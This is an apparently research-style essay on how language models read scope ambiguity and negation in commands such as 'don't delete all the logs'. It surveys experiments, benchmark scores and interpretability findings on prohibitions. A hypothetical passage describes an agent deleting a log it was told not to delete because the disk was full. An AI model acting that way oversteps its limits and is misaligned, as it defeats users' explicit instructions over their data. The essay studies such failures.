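Speaker: S1(u | w, i, q) ∝ L0(q(w) | u, i)^α

Pragmatic listener: L1(w, i, q | u) ∝ S1(u | w, i, q) × P(q) × P(i) × P(w)

Here w is the state of the world, u is what the speaker says, i is the reading, and q is the question the speaker is answering, such as "how many horses jumped?" or "did they all jump?". The answer to q in state w is q(w). The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. The literal listener treats every state that fits the words as equally likely. The speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the right answer. The pragmatic listener infers the state, the reading and the question together from the words, using prior probabilities for each.

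To apply this to "don't delete all the logs", we can let w be the number of logs, out of three, that the user wants deleted. We assume that the user could instead have said nothing, that α is 1, and that the question is how many logs to delete.

1. On the "none" reading, the literal listener is certain that w is 0. On the "not all" reading, 0, 1 and 2 get a probability of 1/3 each. If the user says nothing, all four numbers get 1/4.
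2. A user who wants no deletions and has the "none" reading in mind gives the command with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. With the "not all" reading in mind, the probability is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.57, and it is the same for a user who wants one or two logs deleted.
3. The pragmatic listener multiplies these by the prior probabilities. Suppose the logs are evidence in an investigation, so there is only a 10% chance that the user wants any particular log deleted. The chance that the user wants to keep all three is then 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance of wanting to keep at least one is 0.999. If both readings start out equally likely, "none" gets 0.729 × 0.8 ≈ 0.583 and "not all" gets 0.999 × 0.57 ≈ 0.571, which is 51% against 49%.

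The table adds a second situation, a full disk, in which there is an 80% chance that the user wants any particular log deleted. It also shows the results if "none" starts at 10%. That starting value is more realistic for English, where É. Kiss and Pafel find only the surface-order reading in a similar sentence with "not" first.

| Situation | "None" reading before | "None" reading after | User wants all three logs kept |
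|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Investigation | 50% | 51% | 87% |
| Full disk | 10% | less than 1% | 2% |
| Investigation | 10% | 10% | 76% |

In the last row, the listener is fairly sure that the command means "not all" but still has good reason to keep every log, mostly because the chance that all three should stay was already 73% before the user typed anything. An agent that only works out the most likely reading would miss this.

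The reading people settle on also depends on the question the command answers. If the question is "should all the logs go?", the answer is "no" on both readings. The user is then equally likely to give the command with either reading in mind, so the listener can't tell from the command which one was meant. The full model adds up the results for several questions.

Scontras and Pearl use the model to explain the children's answers. Low expectations of success, or a different idea of what question the speaker is answering, can make a child reject the sentence about the horses even if the child's grammar allows both readings. In their model, these factors affect the answers more than the difficulty of the inverse reading does.

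In *Every ambiguity isn't syntactic in nature*, Chen and van Tiel (2021) tested the model in three experiments. They attribute the variation in how people understand sentences with "every" and "not" almost entirely to such factors, and only marginally to grammar. If they are right, the starting probability of each reading, P(i), is nearly irrelevant.

Later results give some reason for doubt. *Plausibility guides interpretation* applies a similar model, with both readings equally likely at the start, to three sentences about marbles. The researchers compared its predictions with the ratings of 47 people:

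| Sentence | Predicted chance of inverse reading | People's average rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Every marble isn't red | 0.75 | 0.65–0.84 |
| None of the marbles aren't red | 0.70 | 0.27–0.47 |
| Some of the marbles aren't red | 0.21 | 0.07–0.18 |

The model did well on "every" but badly on "none", where people chose the surface reading much more often than it predicted. Grammar may have led them to the surface reading, although a double negative is also hard to understand. Fang's Chinese materials were translations of the English ones, so the difference between English and Mandarin also suggests that grammar matters, at least for sentences with two quantifiers.

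### From statements to commands

These experiments used statements, and people tend to prefer the reading that is more likely to be true. The closest equivalent for a command is the reading the user is more likely to want. The law-school puzzles are the most command-like material described here, because many of their rules specify what someone has to arrange, as in "the official will also assign each runner to represent a different charity". Order, role and choice of quantifier all mattered in those puzzles, so they probably matter for commands too.

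World knowledge should also affect how people read commands, and it can settle the reading. "Have every assistant read a file" could easily mean one shared file, but "Have every assistant delete a file" almost has to mean different files, since only one assistant can delete any given file.

The effect of a previous remark is less likely to carry over to commands given to an AI. The caller's remark that everything had moved to California made "not all" the natural reading of the reply, because at least some things had presumably moved. But if an agent announces that it will delete all the logs and the user objects, the announcement is no evidence that the user wants any of them deleted.

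## Do language models choose the reading that people choose, and do they register the other one?

A language model that reads "assign a reviewer to every ticket" as most people do will usually do what the user wants. When a user means the other reading, the model will get it wrong unless it registers that the sentence can also be read that way. Choosing the common reading and registering the rarer one are different abilities, and neither guarantees that the model can report the ambiguity when asked. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggest that the larger models of the time were good at choosing the common reading, at least partly sensitive to the ambiguity, and bad at reporting it.

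### Choosing the preferred reading

In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) tested models on ambiguous sentences with one reading that most people strongly prefer. They took about 400 suitable sentences from AnderBois and colleagues' law-school puzzles. For 186 of these, they could write two statements, each fitting a different reading. They asked people which statement was more likely and dropped any sentence on which fewer than 75% agreed. Of the 153 sentences left, people preferred the surface reading for 112 and the inverse reading for 41.

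One of the sentences is "there are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table". The model had to choose between "the six chairs are all around the same table" and "the six chairs aren't all around the same table". Each item appeared twice, with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50%.

A model might also choose correctly without using the sentence at all. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the role of world knowledge with "every conference attendee ate a Big Mac". People can use what they know about burgers to decide whether the attendees ate different Big Macs or all ate the same one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the two statements, leaving out the sentence. A model that had been interpreting the sentence should do much worse without it.

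| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | – |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 67% |

GPT-4 clearly used the sentence, since its score fell by 23 percentage points without it. Llama 2 7B did better without the sentence, so its 58% is not evidence that it understood scope. But even GPT-4 could often guess the preferred reading from the statements alone. An agent could similarly choose a reading based on what users normally want and pay little attention to the wording, which would work until a user wanted something unusual.

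The figure for people is the share of answers that matched the majority's choice when 68 English speakers each judged 18 sentences, so GPT-4 agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. About one in ten of the people's answers differed from the majority's, even though the researchers had removed the most disputed sentences. Some of those answers were presumably careless, but an agent works for one user at a time, and if it always chose the majority reading, it would still misunderstand some users.

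Most of the models did worse on sentences where people preferred the inverse reading, although people found both kinds of sentence about equally easy. GPT-4 was an exception, scoring 99% on the inverse sentences and 98% on the surface ones.

### A larger set, with more negation

Only 11 of the 153 sentences involved negation, so they are weak evidence about commands like "don't delete all the logs". To build a larger set, Kamath and colleagues sorted their examples into 13 categories by operator and preferred reading, and had GPT-4 write 100 new items for each. They removed duplicates and poor items by hand, which left 1,062, and asked 278 people to choose the preferred readings. After they dropped the items on which people disagreed, 837 remained, 184 of them with negation. One example with negation is "I didn't pass all of my exams", which has the same structure as the command about logs.

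GPT-4 scored 96% on the larger set and 72% with the sentences removed. Llama 2 70B scored 89% and 72%. GPT-4 had written the items itself, though in a separate session, so its score may be slightly inflated.

The study gives no separate scores for negation, but we can work out a minimum. GPT-4's score of 96% on 837 sentences means about 33 errors. If all 33 were on the 184 sentences with negation, GPT-4 would still have got 151 right, or 82%. The same calculation for Llama 2 70B gives a minimum of only 50%, which is no better than guessing, so we can't tell from its overall score whether it handled negation well.

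The researchers dropped 225 of the 1,062 items, about a fifth, because people didn't agree enough on one reading. This was reasonable for a test that needs right answers, but the dropped items may matter more for an agent than the ones they kept. An agent most needs to notice a second reading in these cases, and accuracy at matching the majority doesn't measure how a model handles them.

### Testing for sensitivity to both readings

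The second experiment used sentences without a strongly preferred reading. Kamath and colleagues measured how probable a model considered two continuations, each of which fits only one reading. They explain the idea with the sentence "Bachi usually meets two professors":

- F1 is "He likes those two professors". It fits only the inverse reading, on which there are two particular professors whom Bachi usually meets.
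- F2 is "It's a different pair each time". It fits only the surface reading, on which the professors can vary.

The two probabilities are hard to interpret on their own because they also depend on how long the continuations are and how common their words are. The method therefore needs a similar control sentence with only the inverse reading. For the Bachi sentence, the control could be "there are two professors whom Bachi usually meets", because F1 is still a sensible continuation but F2 is not.

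If we call the ambiguous sentence S and the control C, a model that registers the ambiguity should satisfy:

P(F1 | S) / P(F2 | S) < P(F1 | C) / P(F2 | C)

Here P(F1 | S) is the probability the model gives to F1 after S. The ratio should be smaller on the left because S leaves room for F2, while C rules it out. Taking logarithms turns each ratio into a difference, and subtracting the left side from the right gives the score, which Kamath and colleagues call α:

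α = [log P(F1 | C) − log P(F2 | C)] − [log P(F1 | S) − log P(F2 | S)]

With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | F1 | F2 | F1 ÷ F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After S | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 |
| After C | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 80 |

With natural logarithms, α is log 80 − log 3, or about 3.3. If the model gave F1 ten times the probability of the alternative after every sentence, both ratios would be 10 and α would be 0.

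People can't report probabilities, so the researchers asked 140 English speakers to rate how natural each continuation sounded and calculated a comparable score from the ratings. They had written 38 items and dropped the 9 for which people's score was negative. They later used GPT-4 and another 223 raters to build a larger set of 110 items, 35 of which involve negation.

Every model had a positive average score on the 110 items, and 76% to 92% of individual scores were positive, depending on the model. Scores from text-davinci-003 correlated with people's at 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experiment excluded GPT-4 because the researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed from it.

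However, a positive α shows only that the model treats S differently from a sentence with only the inverse reading. A model that gave S only the surface reading would also pass. If such a model gave F1 a probability of 0.0001 after S and F2 a probability of 0.008, the ratio after S would be 1/80, and α would rise to about 8.8. A very high score could therefore mean that the model has missed one of the readings.

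A second control that allows only the surface reading would help, such as "on most days, Bachi meets some pair of professors or other". If a model registers both readings, the ratio after S should fall between the ratios after the two controls. The correlation with people's scores is somewhat reassuring, but at 0.48 it leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Asking models to spell out the readings

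Two studies from 2023 reached more pessimistic conclusions. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. About a third of them contain an ambiguity that affects whether the second sentence follows from the first. One pair combines a statement that many schools have banned a novel with "the novel has not been banned in many schools". The second sentence contradicts the first if "not" takes scope over "many". If it means that many schools have no ban, both sentences can be true.

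In one test, models received four worked examples and then had to write out the readings of a new sentence. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's answers and about 90% of the readings written by the dataset's annotators.

Another test gave models a sentence and one of its readings and asked four true-or-false questions: whether the sentence may mean this, doesn't necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, or can only mean it. GPT-4 got 63% of the answers right, where guessing would get 50%. It got all four right for just 2.5% of the readings, where guessing would get 6.25%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it contradicted itself by answering that the sentence could have either reading, that it could *only* have the first, and that it could *only* have the second.

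AmbiEnt covers many kinds of ambiguity, so these figures are only indirect evidence about scope. Liu and colleagues estimated from a sample that 7.6% of the ambiguous items involve scope, but Kamath and colleagues checked all 579 and found only about 20 that do.

*Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested scope more directly by having models translate sentences into logical formulas. Two of its five sentence types were "every cow saw a dog" and "a cow saw every dog", with 200 sentences of each. The prompt showed how to translate the parts of such a sentence but contained no complete example. The paper then checked whether both correct formulas were among the model's five most probable outputs.

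None of the seven models produced both formulas for any of the 400 sentences. Some failed to write either, but GPT-3.5 almost always gave the surface reading of "every cow saw a dog". The five outputs were mostly variations of one formula. Similarly, Llama 3's two SQL queries on AMBROSIA were often variations of one query.

The models did much better when the prompt contained ten complete examples, some translated with one reading and some with the other. If three of the ten examples showed the first reading, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would use that reading for 30% of new sentences. A 2-billion-parameter version of Codegen missed such targets by only about 10 percentage points on average for both types of scope sentence. So it could write both formulas, but it needed examples to show that both were acceptable.

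### Can a model be sensitive to a reading it can't report?

Kamath and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they measured different abilities. The probabilities a model assigns to text may reflect an ambiguity even when the model cannot describe it or translate it into logic. Kamath and colleagues cite Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, who found that asking models questions about language can lead researchers to underestimate the models' linguistic ability.

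To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues converted some of the items from their second experiment into Liu and colleagues' true-or-false format. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64%, and the Llama 2 models scored between 44% and 59%. The models did about as badly on these sentences as on AmbiEnt, so Kamath and colleagues' sentences probably weren't simply easier.

Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo has an α score, so the most useful comparison is between the Llama 2 results. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had a positive α on 89% of the 110 items but answered only 58% of the true-or-false questions correctly. The version without chat training had a positive α on 92% of the items and answered 51% of the questions correctly, but it usually gave most of its probability to words other than "true" and "false", so it may not have treated the text as a question.

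The two more pessimistic studies show signs of the same gap. Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model rated text that followed from either true reading as more probable than text that followed from a sentence with one noun changed. FLAN-T5 succeeded on 81% of items, where guessing would get 33%, although judges had accepted none of the readings it wrote. The test is fairly easy, though, because if the changed sentence is about a library instead of a school, text about libraries will be improbable after the original whichever reading the model adopts.

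The evidence from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues bears more directly on scope. When the largest Codegen model wrote a formula for a sentence with ambiguous scope, it gave only one reading, but its confidence was low at the opening quantifiers, which appear in reverse order in the formula for the other reading.

I think the explanation is plausible but incomplete. The true-or-false questions are awkward even for someone who sees both readings, because they also test the difference between "may mean" and "can only mean". However, a model can pass on the α score without having both readings. The gap between sensitivity and reporting could therefore be smaller than measured.

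If the gap is real, telling an agent to "warn me if my command is ambiguous" won't reliably protect the user, even if the model's probabilities contain a trace of the second reading. A developer with access to those probabilities might be able to detect that reading. Sampling several answers may not be enough, because ten samples from Saparina and Lapata's small model often missed a reading.

Models can also have the reverse problem, recognising an ambiguity when asked about it but not mentioning it otherwise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions such as "who played Annie?", which has different answers for different films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often with 60–80% accuracy. When simply asked the questions, the models usually answered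 more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Some of that recognition was probably a habit of answering "ambiguous", since most models were noticeably worse at identifying the clear questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models even less likely to ask. An agent that has just read a folder of relevant files could do the same, although these questions were about facts and didn't involve the order of operators.

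### "A child climbed every tree"

In the language-learning study described earlier, Fang and colleagues also tested whether seven models preferred the same readings as people. They used 60 English sentences and their Chinese translations, half of the type "every child climbed a tree" and half of the type "a child climbed every tree". Each sentence followed one of two short stories, which supported different readings. The researchers measured the sentence's surprisal, which is low when a model assigns the sentence a high probability after the story. They took lower surprisal after one story as a preference for that story's reading.

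The English results were as follows, with an asterisk where the difference between the two stories was statistically significant:

| Model | Every … a: surface | Every … a: inverse | A … every: surface | A … every: inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.6 | 1.8* | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| BERT-large | 1.4 | 1.7* | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| DistilGPT2 | 3.5 | 4.0* | 4.7 | 4.4* |
| GPT-2, English | 3.4 | 3.8* | 4.6 | 4.3* |
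| GPT-2, Chinese | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama, English | 3.1 | 3.4* | 4.4 | 4.0* |
| Llama, Chinese | 3.2 | 3.6* | 4.3 | 4.0* |

For "every child climbed a tree", the models mostly preferred the surface reading, as people do. For "a child climbed every tree", four of the seven models preferred the inverse reading and the other three showed no significant preference, whereas people prefer the surface reading especially strongly in this type of sentence. A model that made the same mistake with a command would read "have a contractor check every server" as a request for a different contractor for each server, when most people would expect just one.

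The reversal may not come from how the models handle scope. The two stories differ in many words, some of which could make the sentence more likely whichever reading the model has. The α score compares each sentence with a control to reduce this problem, but this design has no such control. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their models, taken together, matched people on both types of scope sentence, including "a cow saw every dog".

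People accept inverse readings more readily in English than in Chinese, but only the two BERT models showed this pattern for both types of sentence. Yet the BERT models were the least human-like on the study's overall measure, which compares the models' preferences with people's ratings. A model can therefore match people well on average and still miss a difference between English and Chinese speakers.

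The seven models were small by current standards, with between 82 million and 7 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues also briefly tested a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1, by asking it for the probability of each sentence after its story. It preferred the surface reading in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and just over 73% of the English ones. If both sentence types counted equally, it preferred the surface reading for at least 93% of the Chinese sentences with "a" first, so there was no general reversal in Chinese. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 46% for English, so a reversal there is still possible.

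The published version of the study (Fang, Li and Cong 2026, in *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs*) adds a test in which the models played a monolingual or bilingual speaker of English or Chinese. These roles affected the results. A model's preferred reading therefore depends partly on its instructions, so a test under one system prompt may not predict how an agent with a different prompt will read the same sentence.

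### Newer models and commands

All of these scope experiments used statements, and nearly all the models are now several generations old, so some of the poor results are probably out of date. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), models had to find three ambiguities planted in each business task. GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 out of 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.96. But the models were told to find exactly three ambiguities, whereas users rarely tell an agent how many their command contains. The ambiguities also concerned things like imprecise definitions and missing context. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, which included the AMBROSIA questions, even Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly answered immediately when they were given no hint.

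Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used worked examples to teach models to identify the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. The models managed this only to some extent, and the difficulty depended on the answer format. This fits the idea that a poor report can reflect the form of the question as well as the model's understanding. But marking the scope of a negation is different from noticing that a sentence allows two possible scopes.

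Tests can also exclude ambiguous sentences before any model is given them. The quality check in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) fails any item in which it is unclear what the negation applies to. This makes sense for a study of how negation changes a model's answers, but it might exclude a command like "don't delete all the logs".

Specifications are closer to commands because they state what a system has to do. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) includes the sentence "every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" in a set of tests for models that translate English into logic. On the surface reading, every rover can stay out of all hazardous areas. On the inverse reading, there is a particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid, but they might not be able to avoid the others. A program that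 checked the rovers against the inverse reading could approve a dangerous design.

None of this shows which reading a current model would choose for an ambiguous command. The larger models of 2023 were already good at choosing the preferred reading in clear cases, so newer models probably are too. It is harder to say whether newer models register the second reading. Calculating α requires the model's probabilities, so GPT-4 was left out, but anyone can calculate it for a model with downloadable weights.

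A test with commands could use the same idea. For "don't delete all the logs", the continuations could be "leave at least one" and "leave every one of them", with "don't delete any logs" as a control for the stricter reading. But an agent also looks at the folder, weighs the rest of the conversation and runs a program, and any of these steps could change which reading it acts on. A more direct test is to give the agent the command and a folder of disposable logs, then check which logs remain.

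## Do language models obey a prohibition whose reading is clear?

Suppose a folder contains logs A, B and C. A user types "don't delete any logs", which clearly protects all three, and the agent deletes A. The agent may have made a scope error by applying "not" to the wrong part of the command. If it took the command to mean "don't delete every log", it could delete A as long as another log remained. Or it may have made a compliance failure, understanding that every log was off limits but deleting A anyway, perhaps because the disk was full and deleting old logs is the usual remedy. The same files remain in both cases, but clearer wording should prevent the scope error and may not affect the compliance failure.

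Changing the command can separate them. "Don't delete log A" has no second operator, so the agent can't get the order of the operators wrong. If A still disappears, that kind of scope error is not the explanation. The number of deleted logs is another clue:

| Command | Scope error | Compliance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delete any logs | May delete one or two, but never all three | May delete all three |
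| Don't delete log A | Keeps A | May delete A |

Each command needs many runs, since an agent with either fault may sometimes keep every log. Running the command without "don't" also helps. If the agent deletes A equally often with or without it, the agent is ignoring the negation. Asking the agent what the command permits is less reliable, because models are bad at reporting readings they seem to register.

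A model may also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to negation. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim criticise earlier work for testing negation separately from knowledge, which leaves it unclear whether an error comes from misreading "not" or from a gap in the model's knowledge.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, avoids that problem by counting only questions that a model answers correctly in their original form. The researchers took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After they removed items with unclear negation, 105,048 pairs remained. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name something else when asked what is *not* the capital.

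The models often repeated an answer they had been told to exclude. The share of repeated answers ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, both open models. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated 40% and 52%. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer, although knowing the answer ought to make it easier to exclude.

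The questions are odd, though. Hardly anyone wants to know what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model may treat "not" as a mistake and answer the question people normally ask. Prohibitions have an obvious purpose, so models may do better with them.

In 2023, larger models seemed to be worse at handling "not". Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, had models complete negated factual sentences and counted the completions that "not" should have ruled out. In the GPT-neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did best. One explanation was that larger models memorise more of their training text, so they still complete "ibuprofen isn't a type of" with "medicine".

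That pattern no longer holds in general. In the October study, Gemma 3's share of repeated answers fell from 61% with 4 billion parameters to 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. Training models to follow instructions probably helped, since Truong and colleagues had already found that it weakened the trend (cited in Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*).

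### "He should not rob the store"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "he should rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted an answer as endorsing the robbery if the model agreed that he should do it or disagreed that he should not. The average endorsement over all the dilemmas was:

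| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The 77% counts how often the small models disagreed with "he should not". They agreed with "he should" 24% of the time and with "he should not" 23% of the time, so they rejected about three quarters of the proposals with either wording. The 77% therefore doesn't show that the word "not" made them support robbery.

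A revised version of the audit adds a measure that shows this. If p₀ is the rate of agreement with "should" and p₁ the rate of agreement with "should not", a consistent model has p₀ + p₁ − 1 = 0. A negative result means that the model disagrees too often with both. The small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) scored −0.54, the US commercial models −0.08 and the Chinese ones +0.16.

Models can do well on average and still fail badly in some cases. In the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models disagreed with "he should not rob the store" 98% of the time.

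Some of those disagreements may not be endorsements of the action. Two trained annotators read 198 answers from across the audit and judged that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not. In 25 of the 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action. The required format put the decision before the reasoning, so a model could write "disagree" and then explain why robbery is wrong. Elkins and Chun used the annotators' labels to estimate endorsement across all the models at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not".

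The third row of the table is also hard to interpret, because its proposal changes more than the negation. Many people would disagree that a father should not save his daughter, whatever they think of robbery. As Elkins and Chun emphasise, the prompts are proposals about a third person, so the results show unstable judgement, especially in small models, rather than disobedience to a command.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, told them to think through the ethical considerations before answering. This hardly helped the small open models, which endorsed the action 80% of the time under "should not", compared with 40% for US commercial models and 27% for Chinese ones. Built-in reasoning modes helped some models. For Grok 4.1, the average gap between the most and least endorsed wordings fell from 48 to 23 percentage points. Other families gained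 less, and in some scenarios the reasoning mode did worse.

### "Do not use the word Paris"

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested real prohibitions, but on a single small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to complete 2,500 prompts such as "the capital of France is" with one word. Each prompt also banned the obvious answer, as in "do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". That ban has only one reading, with no second operator to create ambiguity.

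Rana first measured how probable the word was without the ban, a quantity he writes as P₀. Over 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation roughly followed this formula:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

It gives about 5% for a word the model would never have used and about 45% for one it was certain to use. The measured rates were 5% where P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% where it was at least 0.8, though individual prompts varied widely.

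Naming a banned word can make the model more likely to produce it, but this popular explanation accounts for at most about a quarter of the failures. Rana compared the word's probability with and without the ban, and found that the ban raised it in 27% of the failures but also in 13% of the successes. In the other failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, the ban reduced the probability by 0.90 on average in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of a failure as a case in which the word remained probable enough to appear.

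The model paid more attention to the banned word than to "do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern, another supposed sign of priming, does little to explain the failures.

If the same pattern holds for agents, the prohibitions they are most likely to break are those against whatever they would otherwise do next. "Don't delete any logs" should be safe when the task is to fix a spelling mistake, and less safe when the disk is full. But the 44% doesn't predict how agents will behave, because a model that must give one word and can't say "Paris" has hardly any good answers left, while an agent can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing.

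### What happens inside the model

To trace negation through a model, researchers must inspect its internal numbers, so this work covers open models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between words, and a feed-forward network then changes what the model has stored at each word. The model computes the next word from what it has stored at the last word of the prompt.

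Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "an animal that is not an amphibian is a …", with and without "not". They compared the probabilities of one right and one wrong answer, such as "mammal" and "frog". The models preferred the right answer more than 91% of the time without "not", but only 45–58% of the time with it.

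Yet "not" shifted the balance towards the right answer in 95–98% of the pairs. For example, "frog" might be fifty times as probable as "mammal" without "not" and twice as probable with it. The model has responded to "not", but its answer is still "frog". In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues traced the process as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the word it negates, such as "amphibian" or "gas".
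2. In the middle layers, other heads carry the combined idea to the end of the prompt. "Not gas", for instance, arrives as something close to "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, the researchers found words related to the negated idea among those that these heads promoted.
3. The same heads also suppress words related to the original idea. This effect was weaker, and the researchers found signs of it in just over 30% of the examples.
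4. Later feed-forward networks turn the negated idea into particular answers, such as "metal".
5. Meanwhile, shortcut heads in the middle-to-late layers connect "amphibian" directly to "frog", as if "not" weren't there. If their push is the stronger one, the model answers "frog".

When the researchers switched off late attention, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 45% to 66% in Mistral and from 51% to 68% in Llama. But even at the best setting for each of the six models, 62% to 82% of the errors remained, so the shortcut heads can't be the only cause.

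The October study of repeated answers gives a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. The word "not" creates a signal at the end of the prompt that is much the same whatever the question. This signal weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens those that promote city names in general. It also activates neurons that promote a particular city, such as Paris. Which city they promote hardly depends on the answer the model has to exclude, so they can promote Paris even when the question is about France and Paris is the excluded answer.

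All this also happened when Gemma repeated its answer, but more weakly. One important head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% in successes, and from 38% to 17% in failures. Rana found something similar in Qwen. In failures, feed-forward networks in the last layers pushed harder towards the banned word than they did in successes, and attention pushed less hard against it.

The two accounts of negation are compatible because the model's answer depends on the total of these pushes. A model can fail because the shortcut is strong, because the correction is weak, or both. The October researchers tested their explanation by training Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Average scores on general tests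 barely changed.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, raised the share on the other five benchmarks about as much, to 87%. But it mostly taught the model to give a few favourite answers. When one of these was the answer to exclude, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training.

### One requirement in several wordings

The best evidence on instructions to commercial models comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 100 short questions that each required an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. (None of the Claude, GPT or Gemini models in any of these studies is its company's newest.) The wording of the requirement varied, while the question and the program that counted the words stayed the same. With eight as the example,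 the eleven models in the main analysis did as follows:

| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |
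| Use no word count except eight | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the positive wording scored 49.2%.

Direct negation lowered performance by about 10 percentage points, but the top-scoring double negative did not lower it. This is less surprising given that the three best wordings all contain the phrase "exactly eight words". A model that ignored "do not fail to" would still have a complete instruction in the rest of the sentence.

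Positive wordings fit the same pattern. In a comparison of nine models, "answer using exactly eight words" scored 54.9%, and a longer sentence containing the same phrase scored 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" scored 36.7%, barely better than the 33.8% for "avoid using any number of words other than eight". So a familiar phrase may matter more than positive wording, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

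Five annotators all agreed that "your answer should have no length other than eight words" requires exactly eight words, yet this wording scored 12 points below the positive one. Models that understand the requirement equally well may still differ in how reliably they follow it.

A second task, which required models to use a given keyword exactly once, produced what looks more like a scope error. The models left the keyword out in 23% of answers to the positive wording and in 59% of answers to the "avoid" wording. This would happen if a model applied "avoid" to the keyword itself instead of to using it the wrong number of times, though there could be other reasons. Lee and colleagues' *Thunder-NUBench* tests for related mistakes by having models tell the true negation of a sentence from sentences that merely resemble it. According to Elkins and Chun, models often react to the surface resemblance.

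Hasan and colleagues found that even the form of the negation affects accuracy. They asked 29 models about simple inferences, using either "is it incorrect that …?" or "is it not correct that …?". Average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" and 34% with "not correct". For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. But "is it not correct that …?" often invites agreement, like "isn't it?", and many models answered "yes" much more often with that wording. Answering "yes" to a question read that way isn't a failure to understand "not", and a command like "don't delete any logs" can't be read that way.

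### Is it better to say what to do?

People often advise telling a model what to do instead of what not to do. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by MohammadHossein Rezaei and Eduardo Blanco, who found that adding positive paraphrases improved models' understanding of negated text. The word-count results also mostly support the advice, especially when positive instructions are compared with roundabout wordings that use "avoid" or "except".

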